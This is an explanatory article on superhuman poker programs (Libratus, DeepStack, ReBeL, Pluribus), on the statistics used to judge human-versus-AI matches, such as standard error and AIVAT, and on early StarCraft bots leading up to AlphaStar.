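The third component reduced the rounding that remained in the early rounds. After each day of its 2017 match, Libratus picked three first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any in the blueprint. It worked on a response to each overnight. If the calculation had settled by morning, Libratus added the bet size and the response to the blueprint. So if the professionals kept making the $150 bet in the first round, Libratus might round it on Monday and have a response calculated for that size by Tuesday.

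Unlike Poki, which studied its opponents to exploit their habits, Libratus mostly used their play to find gaps in its own strategy, and the repairs held against any other player. As a partial exception, some overnight calculations assumed that opponents would use only the new bet size. These were riskier, and Libratus relied on them only if its opponents chose that size most of the time.

### DeepStack

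While Brown and Sandholm were working on Libratus, researchers in Alberta and Prague independently developed a similar idea and applied it from the first bet of a hand. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, describe a program that has no blueprint. Instead, it keeps two lists during a hand. One gives the probability that DeepStack itself would hold each possible hand, considering how it has played so far. The other gives an upper limit on how much each of the opponent's possible hands should be able to win. Whenever DeepStack has to act, it goes through the following steps, which Moravčík and colleagues call continual re-solving:

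1. Build a game that starts from the actual pot and public cards, in which the opponent can take the value on the second list instead of playing on.
2. Solve this game with a form of CFR and choose an action from the solution.
3. Update both lists to reflect that action, then throw the strategy away.
4. When a new public card appears, remove the hands that it makes impossible and replace the opponent's values with the ones calculated for that card.

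The lists don't change when the opponent acts. The values already allow for the opponent's best action, so they remain valid whichever action the opponent takes. If the opponent bets $150, DeepStack therefore solves its next game from a pot that includes that exact amount, without having to round it.

Solving every such game to the end of the hand would take far too long. In the first two rounds, DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the current round, then uses a neural network to estimate what each hand is worth from the size of the pot, the public cards and the probabilities of both players' hands. Moravčík and colleagues trained the network for the third round on 10 million randomly generated situations that they had solved in advance. They then used it to help solve another million situations, on which they trained the second-round network.

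DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes when it looks ahead, which leaves about 10 million decision points to solve. One graphics card could solve them in under five seconds. Moravčík and colleagues proved that continual re-solving approaches an equilibrium if the network is accurate enough and the program has enough time, but the proof doesn't cover the version with only a few bet sizes.

In November and December 2016, 33 players from 17 countries played against DeepStack online. The International Federation of Poker helped recruit them, and all described themselves as professionals. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, with prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars for the best three who finished. Only 11 did. DeepStack won 492 mbb/hand over all 44,852 hands, or 486 after a correction for luck.

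DeepStack won 394 mbb/hand against the 11 who finished. It beat ten of them by statistically significant margins, including Phil Laak, who had played Polaris in 2007 and lost 212 mbb/hand to DeepStack. Martin Sturc did best, losing 70 mbb/hand, a margin that could be due to luck. Two others lost more than 1,000 mbb/hand, although folding every hand would have lost them only 750. Weak opponents therefore raised DeepStack's average margin.

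Brown and Sandholm objected that these professionals did not specialize in heads-up no-limit. They added that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs, whereas Libratus had clearly beaten the 2016 competition winner. Spice (2017), in *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*, also wrote that DeepStack had not yet played top professionals.

Moravčík and colleagues had argued before these objections appeared that matches between programs are a poor test. Slumbot and Act1, two leading competition programs, were nearly even when they played each other, but Lisý and Bowling's counter-strategy showed that Act1 was about 1,300 mbb/hand less exploitable than Slumbot. The counter-strategy won more than 3,000 mbb/hand against each of them but lost at least 350 mbb/hand to DeepStack. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacked the flaws of earlier programs, though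 a better counter-strategy might have found a serious weakness.

The objection about the human opponents is harder to answer. DeepStack beat professionals at no-limit a few weeks before Libratus did, but its results don't show that it could beat the best specialists. Its developers, Moravčík and colleagues, called it "expert-level" in their paper's title.

### Libratus against four specialists

Libratus played its match from 11 to 30 January 2017, in the casino where Claudico had played. Its opponents were Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all among the top ten heads-up specialists, according to Brown and Sandholm. They played 120,000 hands. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they split another $120,000 according to how much each outperformed the worst-performing member of the team, so all of them had a reason to play well to the end.

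The professionals studied Libratus together throughout the match. Sandholm says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* that they became more aggressive early in the hand, presumably to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus recomputed its strategy. Libratus still finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, or 147 mbb/hand, about three times what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. Less than two years earlier, Claudico had lost 92 mbb/hand to a team that included Kim and Les.

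Libratus finished ahead of all four players, but by different margins. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) report in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* that it beat Kim, who did best of the four, by only 29 mbb/hand, with a standard deviation of 78. The match therefore doesn't show that Libratus was better than Kim. Libratus also didn't play Polk, the top-ranked player on the team that had beaten Claudico. Still, it beat a group of leading specialists by a wide margin, even though they had money at stake and 20 days to look for weaknesses. This is strong evidence that Libratus was superhuman in the sense that it would beat the best people in the long run. The match doesn't show that it was close to unbeatable, as Cepheus is in the limit game, and nobody has measured Libratus's exploitability in the full game.

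### ReBeL and Student of Games

DeepStack and Libratus both depended on knowledge of poker, for instance in how they grouped hands or generated training situations. In 2020 researchers at Facebook introduced ReBeL, which needed much less. They wanted a method like that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by combining self-play with search, or looking ahead from the current position before each move. AlphaZero's method relies on every position having a definite value. In poker, the cards and bets alone don't determine a position's value, which also depends on how likely each player is to hold each hand.

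Brown and colleagues therefore redefined a position as the public cards and bets together with the probabilities of the cards each player might hold. Imagine that each player receives one card but can't look at it. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each card they might have. A referee who can see the cards then picks an action using those probabilities. Everyone hears the announcements and sees the action, so everyone can work out the same probabilities for both players' cards, and nobody has private information. The best strategy is the same as in the ordinary game, but each position now has a definite value in any two-player zero-sum game.

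ReBeL learns these values with a neural network. It starts at the beginning of a hand, solves the next part of the game with CFR, uses the result as a training example, and moves to a position the solution could lead to. DeepStack's network had learned from random situations, most of which would never come up in real play. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random. In their tests on simplified hold'em, a network trained on random situations learned nothing useful, while one trained through self-play did well.

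ReBeL then played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim and won by 165 mbb/hand, with a standard deviation of 69. Brown and colleagues call this superhuman, but ReBeL played only one specialist, so there is less evidence from human opponents than there was for Libratus. ReBeL beat Kim by 136 mbb/hand more than Libratus did, but the combined standard deviation of the two results is about 104, so luck could easily explain the difference, and it doesn't show that ReBeL was the stronger program.

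ReBeL can also work out a strategy in seconds for any number of chips, whereas earlier programs generally needed retraining if the players' stacks changed. This would make it more useful for cheating in real games. Brown and colleagues cited that risk when they decided not to release their poker code, and released a version for the dice game Liar's Dice instead.

DeepMind's Student of Games, published in 2023, used one algorithm for games with and without hidden information. Like ReBeL, it combined self-play with search. It played strong chess and Go, and beat the strongest openly available program at heads-up no-limit hold'em.

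## How many hands does it take to show that a program is better?

Claudico lost to four professionals by 92 mbb/hand in 2015, and its university, Carnegie Mellon, called the match a statistical tie. When Libratus won by 147 mbb/hand in 2017, the university quoted the program's developers as saying that this was not simply luck. Whether such a margin reflects skill depends on the number of hands played and how much luck affected each one.

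### Working out the standard error

The standard error measures how far luck typically moves an average result:

standard error = standard deviation of a single hand / √(number of hands)

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so playing four times as many hands only halves it. If two players are equally good, their average result will fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero 95% of the time. Researchers usually call a result outside that range statistically significant.

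For Libratus, Brown and Sandholm give a P value of 0.0002, meaning that equal players would produce a margin this large about once in 5,000 matches. The margin was therefore roughly 3.7 standard errors, so one standard error was about 40 mbb/hand. Multiplying that by the square root of the 120,000 hands played (about 346) gives a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hand. In limit hold'em the standard deviation is around 5, so a no-limit match needs almost eight times as many hands to detect the same edge.

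The 95% interval for Libratus's edge runs from about 70 to 225 mbb/hand, entirely above the professional benchmark of 50. The results against individual players are much less certain. Over one player's 30,000 hands, the standard error is about 81 mbb/hand, so Libratus would have needed to beat that player by nearly 160 for a significant result, which is more than its average margin.

Smaller edges take far more hands to detect. For an edge of 50 mbb/hand to equal 1.96 standard errors, the standard error has to be about 25.5. Dividing the standard deviation of 14,000 by 25.5 and squaring the result gives about 300,000 hands. Four professionals playing 1,500 hands a day each, the pace of the Libratus match, would need 50 days. Even then, a program whose true edge was exactly 50 would have an even chance of a significant result, because its measured edge would fall below 50 half the time by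 luck. An 80% chance would take about 600,000 hands.

### Was Claudico's loss a tie?

If the standard deviation in Claudico's match was also 14 big blinds, the standard error over 80,000 hands was about 49.5 mbb/hand. The professionals' lead was then 1.85 standard errors, and equal players would produce a lead that large, for one side or the other, about 6% of the time. This agrees with Ganzfried, who reports that the result was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. The professionals finished 732,713 chips ahead and would have needed about 776,000 to reach the 95% level, a difference of little more than two full stacks of 20,000.

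Tuomas Sandholm, who led the project, said that "even pulling off a statistical tie with them is a tremendous achievement," according to the university's announcement, Spice and Watts (2015), *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*. He pointed out that the humans' lead was less than half of 1% of the $170 million in play money bet during the match. Doug Polk replied, "I wouldn't say that's a tie," according to Crowe (2015), in *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*. With a few hundred hands left, Polk had told the Los Angeles Times (2015), in *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros*, that if the program had been ahead, "I don't think they'd have the same attitude."

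Polk had the better argument. The 95% interval for the professionals' edge runs from about −5 to 189 mbb/hand, which is consistent with equal skill but also with an edge almost four times what a professional hopes for. Only a narrow interval close to zero would show that the two sides were about equal. Sandholm's comparison with the total amount bet doesn't show this either. A professional who won 50 mbb/hand over 80,000 hands would collect 400,000 chips, which is only 0.24% of the $170 million bet, and the four professionals won 0.43%.

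Sandholm was right that the result missed the usual threshold. A one-sided test, used to check only whether the humans were better, has a lower threshold of about 650,000 chips, which their lead exceeded. But such a test is fair only if the researchers choose the direction in advance, and Sandholm said his team had no idea how Claudico would do.

The result can also depend on when the lead is tested. *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) reported that the professionals led by 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands, when a lead of about 600,000 counted as significant. They won only about 106,000 more in the second half, while the threshold kept rising with the number of hands. If people check the score repeatedly and stop when it looks significant, they are more likely to mistake luck for skill, so the total at the planned end is the fairer test.

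By the end of the year, *Claudico* (Brown and Sandholm, 2015) described the program as the first to play no-limit hold'em "at a competitive level with the very best humans". The match doesn't contradict this, but it is better evidence that the humans were still ahead.

### Duplicate deals and all-in equity

The simplest way to reduce the effect of luck is a duplicate format like the one in the Polaris and Claudico matches. Ganzfried gives an example in which one player holds a pair of aces against the program's kings and wins $5,000. In the other room, the program holds the aces against a second player's kings and wins $10,000. The first result alone suggests that the human played better, but the program won $5,000 more with the same hand, which suggests that it did.

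Duplicate deals don't remove all the luck. If the program bluffs at random with a certain hand, it might bluff in one room and check in the other, and the two pots would develop differently even with the same cards. The format also needs two players for every deal, so Claudico's 80,000 hands contained only 40,000 different deals.

All-in equity applies to hands where a player has bet everything before the last public cards appear. Since nobody has any decisions left, the scorer can replace the actual result with the average over all the cards that could still come. When Claudico folded its ace and four, it had about a 33% chance of winning. If both players had put in all 20,000 of their chips, Claudico would have won or lost 20,000. All-in equity would have recorded a loss of about 6,800, because a 33% share of the 40,000-chip pot is 13,200, which is 6,800 less than Claudico would have put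 in.

### How AIVAT removes more of the luck

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) extended this idea to every card and to the program's own random choices. For each of these events, the method subtracts the estimated value of the actual outcome from the average estimated value of all possible outcomes, then adds the difference to the score. A lucky card therefore lowers the score, and an unlucky one raises it.

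As a simplified example, suppose a program plays in Anna's seat in the betting game, where strong and worthless hands are equally likely. It bets all its strong hands and half its worthless ones, so it bets on three quarters of hands. The human in Ben's seat always folds. The program wins 100 chips when it bets and nothing when it checks, so it averages 75 chips per hand.

A strong hand is therefore worth 100 chips and a worthless one 50, so the average before the deal is 75. If the program gets a worthless hand, AIVAT adds 25 chips for the bad card. If the program then bluffs, AIVAT subtracts 50, because bluffing is worth 100 and the average of bluffing and checking is 50. The corrected score is 100 + 25 − 50, or 75, and with these estimates every other hand also scores 75.

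If the estimates wrongly assume that the human calls half the time, a strong hand seems to be worth 150 chips and a worthless one 0 chips, whether the program bluffs or checks with it.

| Program's hand and action | How often | Chips won | Score with good estimates | Score with poor estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, bets | 50% | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Worthless, bluffs | 25% | 100 | 75 | 175 |
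| Worthless, checks | 25% | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Average | | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Standard deviation | | 43 | 0 | 61 |

The poor estimates make the scores vary more than the plain chip counts do, but the average is still correct. AIVAT subtracts 75 chips for a strong hand and adds 75 for a worthless one, and since each comes up half the time, the corrections average out to zero. This holds for any fixed estimates, as long as the probabilities are right. Researchers know the probabilities for the cards and for their own program's choices, but not for the human's, so AIVAT makes no correction for the human's choices.

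Burch and colleagues proved that the full method is unbiased, so a player can't improve their expected score by adjusting their play to it. The method also averages over the other hands the program could have held when it made the same bets, as Johanson did when he reanalysed the Polaris matches.

In a test on a million hands of no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 13 big blinds to 4. An earlier method that corrected only for the cards reduced it to 10.6. With a standard deviation about a third as large, researchers need only about a tenth as many hands. Burch and colleagues achieved AIVAT's reduction with crude estimates from a very small abstraction.

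DeepStack's neural network provided better estimates, and Moravčík and colleagues report an 85% reduction in the standard deviation. Before the correction, DeepStack's margin of 492 mbb/hand was just over four standard errors from zero, which implies a 95% interval of at least ±190 mbb/hand. The corrected margin of 486 mbb/hand was more than 20 standard errors from zero, so the interval was less than ±50 mbb/hand.

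AIVAT made even more difference to the individual results. An 85% reduction in standard deviation makes 3,000 hands as informative as about 130,000 uncorrected ones, more than were played in the whole Libratus match. Without AIVAT, luck could have explained a margin of over 700 mbb/hand against one player.

The table shows how many hands a margin needs to reach the 95% level, starting from a standard deviation of 14 big blinds.

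| Margin (mbb/hand) | No correction | Standard deviation cut by 68% | Standard deviation cut by 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 (Libratus) | 35,000 | 3,600 | 800 |
| 92 (Claudico's opponents) | 90,000 | 9,200 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 300,000 | 31,000 | 6,800 |
| 10 | 7.5 million | 770,000 | 170,000 |

AIVAT appeared too late for Claudico's match. If it had reduced the standard deviation by 68% and left the margin near 92, the result would have been clearly significant and hard to call a tie.

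### When the correction itself misleads

AIVAT is unbiased only if researchers choose their estimates before they see the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) instead tuned the estimates using the results of 10,000 published hands between Pluribus and 13 professionals. They corrected only for the cards, because they didn't know the probabilities of Pluribus's choices. When they tuned the estimates to make the scores vary as little as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By tuning the estimates differently, they could make any player appear to have won or lost on the same hands, with overwhelming statistical significance either way.

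Kim and Sandholm know of no published result that made this mistake. DeepStack's developers trained its network before the match, so they couldn't have fitted it to the results.

In the same work, Kim and Sandholm reduced the number of hands needed by giving less weight to hands with less certain estimates. This lowered the standard error from 99 to 75 mbb/hand, equivalent to needing 43% fewer hands. The weighting can introduce a bias, which they put at about 3 mbb/hand. But without the weighting, their corrections added noise, as the poor estimates did in the betting game, and the plain chip counts had a lower standard error of 88.

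### Independent hands, tired players and changing programs

The standard error formula assumes that hands are independent and that the players' skill stays the same. Resetting both stacks after every hand helps, because a big win doesn't affect the next hand's starting chips. But players learn from earlier hands, and losing may change how they play. Brown and Sandholm therefore say that their P value holds only if the hands count as independent and identically distributed. *Libratus*, a shorter paper of theirs, gives the same 99.98% significance without stating that condition.

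The condition probably doesn't change the conclusion about Libratus. Its margin would still be statistically significant unless the hands were so dependent on one another that 120,000 of them gave less information than about 35,000 independent ones. But playing more hands against the same four people can't show how other specialists would have done.

Claudico and Libratus also changed during their matches. A supercomputer kept refining Claudico's strategy, and Claudico's makers removed its largest bets partway through. Crowe attributes the fall in Polk's lead, from 400,368 chips after the first week to 213,671 at the end, to a change of strategy. But luck typically moves one player's total by about 140,000 chips over 10,000 hands, so this drop is weak evidence that Claudico had improved. The professionals together won 149 mbb/hand in the first 42,100 hands and 28 mbb/hand in the rest, and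 luck could explain that difference too. Libratus added responses to new bets overnight, so its margin is an average over several versions, whereas DeepStack's strategy stayed fixed.

Fatigue is harder to assess because it can shift the average without making the standard error larger. Claudico's opponents played from 11 a.m. to 10 p.m. and often studied the day's hands for several hours afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Near the end of the match, Dong Kim told the paper that they all just wanted to finish. The professionals won anyway, so tiredness may have hidden part of their advantage. Libratus's opponents also played from morning to evening, for 20 days. Some of its margin may reflect their exhaustion rather than a difference in skill, but there is no way to tell from the match how much.

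Prizes can also affect play. Each of Claudico's opponents received $10,000, and they shared another $60,000 in proportion to how far each finished ahead of the lowest scorer. By that formula, Bjorn Li earned about $44,700 and Jason Les, who finished last, got $10,000. The formula rewarded good play, but a player far behind lost no money by falling further back, so he had a reason to take risks.

DeepStack's opponents had weaker incentives, since only the top three finishers won a prize. Moravčík and colleagues ranked players by AIVAT score, which made it harder to win through lucky cards. But a player with a poor score had little reason to continue. The 22 who stopped early lost about 740 mbb/hand on average, compared with 394 for the 11 who finished. The 394 figure is therefore the better guide to DeepStack's edge over professionals who took the match seriously.

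## Was Pluribus superhuman at six-player poker?

In 2019 Pluribus finished ahead of professionals at six-player no-limit tables, after a statistical correction for luck. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm claimed it was stronger than top human professionals. It was very probably better than the average professional it played. But its results don't show that it was better than Linus Loeliger, who, according to Facebook AI, is considered by many to be the world's best at this form of poker.

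### Equilibrium with three players

Libratus and DeepStack were designed to approximate a Nash equilibrium, because a player who follows one in a two-player zero-sum game can't lose on average. A coin game shows why this guarantee disappears with three players. Anna, Ben and Carla each secretly choose heads or tails. Anyone who chooses differently from the other two collects a chip from each of them. If all three match, nobody pays.

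In one equilibrium, Anna chooses heads and the others choose tails. Anna wins two chips, and neither Ben nor Carla can do better by switching alone. There are similar equilibria in which Ben or Carla is the odd one out. Now suppose each player chooses heads, following the equilibrium in which they win. Each is playing an equilibrium strategy, but their combined choices aren't an equilibrium, because any one of them could win two chips by switching to tails.

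Anna could toss a fair coin instead, which is an equilibrium if the others do the same. But if Ben always chooses heads and Carla always chooses tails, Anna matches one of them every time and pays the other. She loses a chip every round, even if Ben and Carla have never spoken to each other. With only two players, Ben wins whatever Anna loses, so a strategy that protects her against his best play protects her against anything he does. With three players, Ben's choice can also move chips from Anna to Carla.

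Finding an equilibrium is harder too. Brown and Sandholm note that the best complete algorithms for games with more than two players can handle only a handful of strategies per player. With six players, CFR still eliminates any action that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do, but its average strategy may never approach an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat elite professionals consistently instead of finding an equilibrium.

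These problems affect poker less than the coin game, because poker players have little chance to cooperate and most of them fold early. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues object in *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) that nobody knows how well such programs play when everyone stays in, because so many hands are down to two players after the first betting round. This limits what Pluribus shows about multiplayer games in general, but it matters less for six-player hold'em, where early folding is part of good play.

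### A rough blueprint

Like Libratus, Pluribus began with a blueprint for the whole game, computed with a sampling version of CFR called Monte Carlo CFR. Six copies of the program played simulated hands against one another, and the algorithm updated one player's regrets after each hand.

The first hands were played almost at random, so the regrets from them were misleading. Pluribus therefore gave later hands more weight for the first 400 minutes. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, suspect that this made the calculation about three times as fast.

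The blueprint took eight days to compute on one server and was much coarser than Libratus's. Libratus had sorted hands into more than a million buckets in each of the last two rounds, while Pluribus used 200 buckets in every round after the first. In the second round, each bucket covered 6,434 situations on average. This was enough because Pluribus normally followed the blueprint only in the first round, where it treated every hand separately. From the second round on, it always computed a new strategy during play.

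### Looking only part of the way ahead

When Libratus computed a strategy during play, it solved the game to the end of the hand. That calculation grows exponentially with the number of players. So when more than two players remained in the second round, Pluribus looked ahead only to the start of the third round or to the second raise, whichever came first. In later rounds, or against a single opponent, it still searched to the end of the hand.

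A program that stops searching early needs values for the positions at its depth limit. Chess programs give each position a fixed value, but this fails in games with hidden information. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program looks one move ahead and assumes that its opponent will choose each reply a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors all seem to be worth zero, so the program may play rock every time, and a real opponent would switch to paper.

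*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) proposed letting the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock no longer looks safe if the opponent can choose to play paper. In a two-player zero-sum game, the solution is part of a Nash equilibrium if the opponent has enough strategies to choose from. But only the opponent had this choice, which made the program too defensive.

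Pluribus modelled every player still in the hand, including itself, as choosing between the blueprint and versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. To make the folding version, the program multiplied each probability of folding by five, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 100%. If the blueprint folded 20% of the time, called 60% and raised 20%, the folding version folded 56%, called 33% and raised 11%.

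From the second round on, Pluribus went through these steps:

1. Estimate how likely each player, including Pluribus, is to hold each possible pair of cards. Pairs with which a player would often have taken the actions seen so far become more likely.
2. Build a game that starts at the beginning of the current betting round and includes a few raise sizes. Treat every hand separately in this round, and sort hands into 500 buckets for each later round.
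3. At the depth limit, let each remaining player pick one of the four continuation strategies, or a mixture of them, without seeing what the others pick.
4. Solve this game with a form of CFR, which produces a strategy for every hand Pluribus could be holding.
5. Choose an action at random, using the probabilities for the hand it actually holds.
6. If an opponent bets an amount that the game left out, add that bet and solve the game again from the start of the round.

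Step 4 covers every hand, so Pluribus could balance its bluffs against its strong bets and avoid Heron's mistake in the betting game.

Step 1 assumes that the opponents have been playing as Pluribus would in their place. This is the unsafe method from the coin-selling game, and it can make a strategy easy to exploit. Brown and Sandholm used it because it tends to do better in actual matches and was about four times as fast at six-player tables. Pluribus reduced the risk by starting its calculation from the beginning of the betting round, which allowed for opponents who had played differently at any point in that round.

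### The experiments

In the first experiment, 13 professionals took turns playing against one copy of Pluribus, five at a time. They played 10,000 hands online over 12 days, usually at four tables at once. They knew which player was the program but saw only aliases for each other. They shared $50,000, and each earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand depending on their results after correcting for luck. They didn't see those corrected results until the end.

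In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Elias had won four World Poker Tour titles, and Ferguson had won the main event of the World Series of Poker in 2000. Each received $2,000, and the one who did better got another $2,000. To reduce luck further, Brown and Sandholm replayed every hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted that copy's result from the human's. Loeliger later played 5,000 hands in the same format.

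The table gives Pluribus's margins in mbb/hand, corrected with AIVAT. The P values are one-sided. Facebook AI reported no P value for Loeliger, but the margin and standard error imply about 0.31.

| Opponents | Hands | Margin | Standard error | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| Elias and Ferguson combined | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
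| Elias | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |
| Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.31 |

Scientific American's *Humans Fold* pointed out that Pluribus's win rate was lower than those of Libratus and DeepStack. But players at a six-player table fold most hands early, so the same difference in skill produces a smaller margin per hand. According to Facebook AI, 50 mbb/hand is more than professionals typically expect to win even at tables that include amateurs.

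### Were 10,000 hands enough?

Pluribus won the first experiment by 1.91 standard errors. Claudico had lost by about 1.85 in 2015, which Carnegie Mellon called a statistical tie. Pluribus's result counts as significant only because Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which has a lower threshold. With a two-sided test, the P value would be about 0.056, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

A few hands could also noticeably change the result. The professionals played 13 more hands than planned, and including those hands would raise the margin to 50.9. This probably explains why Facebook AI's announcement gives a P value of 0.021 instead of 0.028.

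The second experiment makes the case much stronger. Across both experiments, Pluribus was about 2.9 standard errors ahead, even with Loeliger's hands included. A program no better than its opponents would do that well less than once in 500 attempts.

This calculation depends on AIVAT. Paterson and Sanders (2025), in *Playing the Player*, object that Pluribus lost chips in the first experiment before the AIVAT correction. The supplement's scores for the individual professionals, which correct only for the cards they were dealt, also imply a loss. Multiplying each score by the number of hands that person played and adding the results puts the humans about 725 big blinds ahead. On this measure, Pluribus lost about 73 mbb/hand.

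The AIVAT result could still be right. The standard error of this simpler score is probably around 80 mbb/hand, so a program with a true edge of 48 mbb/hand would do this badly in somewhat fewer than one match in ten. Facebook AI defended the correction by arguing that top professionals commonly lose money over 10,000 hands through bad luck alone. AIVAT reduced the variance by a factor of about nine, so 10,000 hands were about as informative as 90,000 uncorrected ones.

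Paterson and Sanders also mistakenly describe AIVAT as a measure of how closely Pluribus followed a perfect version of itself. AIVAT starts from the chips a player actually won and stays unbiased even when its estimates are poor.

A better objection is that outsiders can't check the corrected score. Checking it requires the probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions, and even Kim and Sandholm didn't have those. Brown and Sandholm published the hands but withheld the code because people play poker for money. *Rational AI* (2021) used the same hands to compare how people and Pluribus respond to triggers of irrational play, and warned that some of the data may be mislabelled.

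### Were these the best players?

Four of the 13 professionals in the first experiment were Jimmy Chou, Dong Kim, Jason Les and Daniel McAulay, the heads-up specialists who had lost to Libratus. Brown and Sandholm had criticised DeepStack's test because its opponents didn't specialise in the game, and the same criticism applies to at least part of this group. The aliases also hide how many hands each of them played.

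Pluribus's profit at a table with five people also doesn't show that it was better than each of them. The supplement reports positive scores for six of the 13 professionals. The one who played the most hands won 142 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 86. Brown and Sandholm warn that luck makes it impossible to draw conclusions about individuals from these figures, so the experiment doesn't rule out that some of the professionals were as good as Pluribus or better.

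Loeliger's match was the most direct test against a leading specialist. The 95% interval for Pluribus's edge over him runs from about −15 to 25 mbb/hand, so either could have been the better player. *SpinGPT* (2025) also notes that one top professional finished roughly even. The format may even have favoured Pluribus, because its five copies, though unable to cooperate deliberately, had learned to play at tables full of copies of themselves. As in Anna's coin game, a strong player with a different style could lose at such a table without being a worse player.

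According to gwern in *Pluribus*, an online discussion of the results, Noam Brown said that Loeliger's match ended after the final version of the paper had been submitted, and that including the match wasn't worth a delay. In the same discussion, Brown said that the professionals hadn't found any weaknesses and didn't seem to expect to find any with more time. Pluribus's results showed no sign of decline over the 12 days.

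Elias had found weaknesses in an earlier version, which bluffed too often. The researchers retrained the program after he and others made suggestions, and he said he could no longer find any holes. One commenter reported second-hand that another participant still thought Pluribus had holes and wasn't that strong. gwern replied that nobody had exploited those holes.

Brown told Scientific American that he "would certainly characterize that as a superhuman performance". If "superhuman" means beating elite professionals as a group, he was probably right. But nobody has shown that Pluribus was reliably better than the best six-player specialists.

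### Later tests

A longer match against specialists could have settled the question, but no stronger public test at six-player tables seems to have been reported by 2026. ReBeL, which Brown helped develop, played Dong Kim heads-up. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) calls the commercial program GTO Wizard AI the strongest at no-limit hold'em, based on a heads-up match against another program. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) uses six-player tables, but to compare language models with one another.

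Paterson and Sanders tested their own program, Patrick, over 64,267 hands for real money in 2023. It won 138 mbb/hand before the site's fees and 30 after. But the blinds were one and two cents, and the average player at those stakes lost 130 mbb/hand after fees, so the trial doesn't show how Patrick would do against professionals.

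## Why were StarCraft programs weak for so long, and how strong did AlphaStar become?

In October 2017, nine months after Libratus beat four poker specialists, the professional StarCraft player Song Byung-gu beat four leading StarCraft programs in 27 minutes of play. Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players. It learned first from human games and then by playing against programs trained to find its weaknesses. But its ratings stayed well below those of the best professionals.

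### Scripted programs for Brood War

Early research used StarCraft: Brood War, released in 1998. Each player commands one of three races (Terran, Zerg or Protoss), which have different units and buildings. In 2009, fans released BWAPI, an unofficial interface that lets programs play the game. According to *Multi-platform Version of StarCraft* (2018), researchers could then compare their programs directly in three tournaments, AIIDE, CIG and SSCAIT. The first AIIDE competition, in 2010, had 17 entrants. The 2017 competition had 28, and every pair played 110 games, for a total of 41,580 (AIIDE, 2017).

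Most StarCraft programs, which players call bots, followed hand-written rules. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) describes the main methods as state machines and heuristic search. A state machine switches between fixed behaviours when certain conditions hold. A simple one might gather minerals until it has enough for a barracks, train soldiers until it has 20, attack, and retreat if it loses half of them. Heuristic search scores possible moves with a rough rule and picks the best one, for instance when deciding whether to fight a nearby group of enemies.

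Scripted bots never get tired or forget a step, but they always respond to a given situation in the same way. According to *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (2014), such programs typically tried to overwhelm people with hundreds of orders per minute. People often won anyway, through better technology and positioning, surprise attacks, and tricks that exploited a program's predictable behavior. Oriol Vinyals, who later co-led the AlphaStar project, was on the team that won the first competition in 2010. He told Scientific American (*AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*) that he had already considered machine learning, "but it was just too early".

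Even the best bots had opponents they couldn't reliably beat. In the 2017 AIIDE results, the top ten formed a loop in which each bot beat the next, and the seventh-place bot beat the winner.

Learning from practice games didn't immediately fix this. *Macro action selection with deep reinforcement learning in StarCraft* (2018) describes LastOrder, a bot that used reinforcement learning to choose its next high-level action. After training against the 28 bots from the 2017 competition, it won 83% of 8,000 games against them. But it finished only 11th of 25 in the 2018 competition, partly because it had trained against just four Terran bots and so did badly against new ones.

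Song played four programs at Sejong University in Seoul. The Korea Times (2017) ranked two of them, Australia's ZZZKBot and Norway's TSCMOO, as the top two StarCraft programs. The others were Facebook's CherryPi and the university's own MJ Bot. The shortest game lasted four and a half minutes and the longest ten and a half (Tyson, 2017, *Humans still reign supreme in StarCraft gaming*). The BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game* reported that TSCMOO performed 19,000 actions per minute, more than 30 times as many as the fastest professionals.

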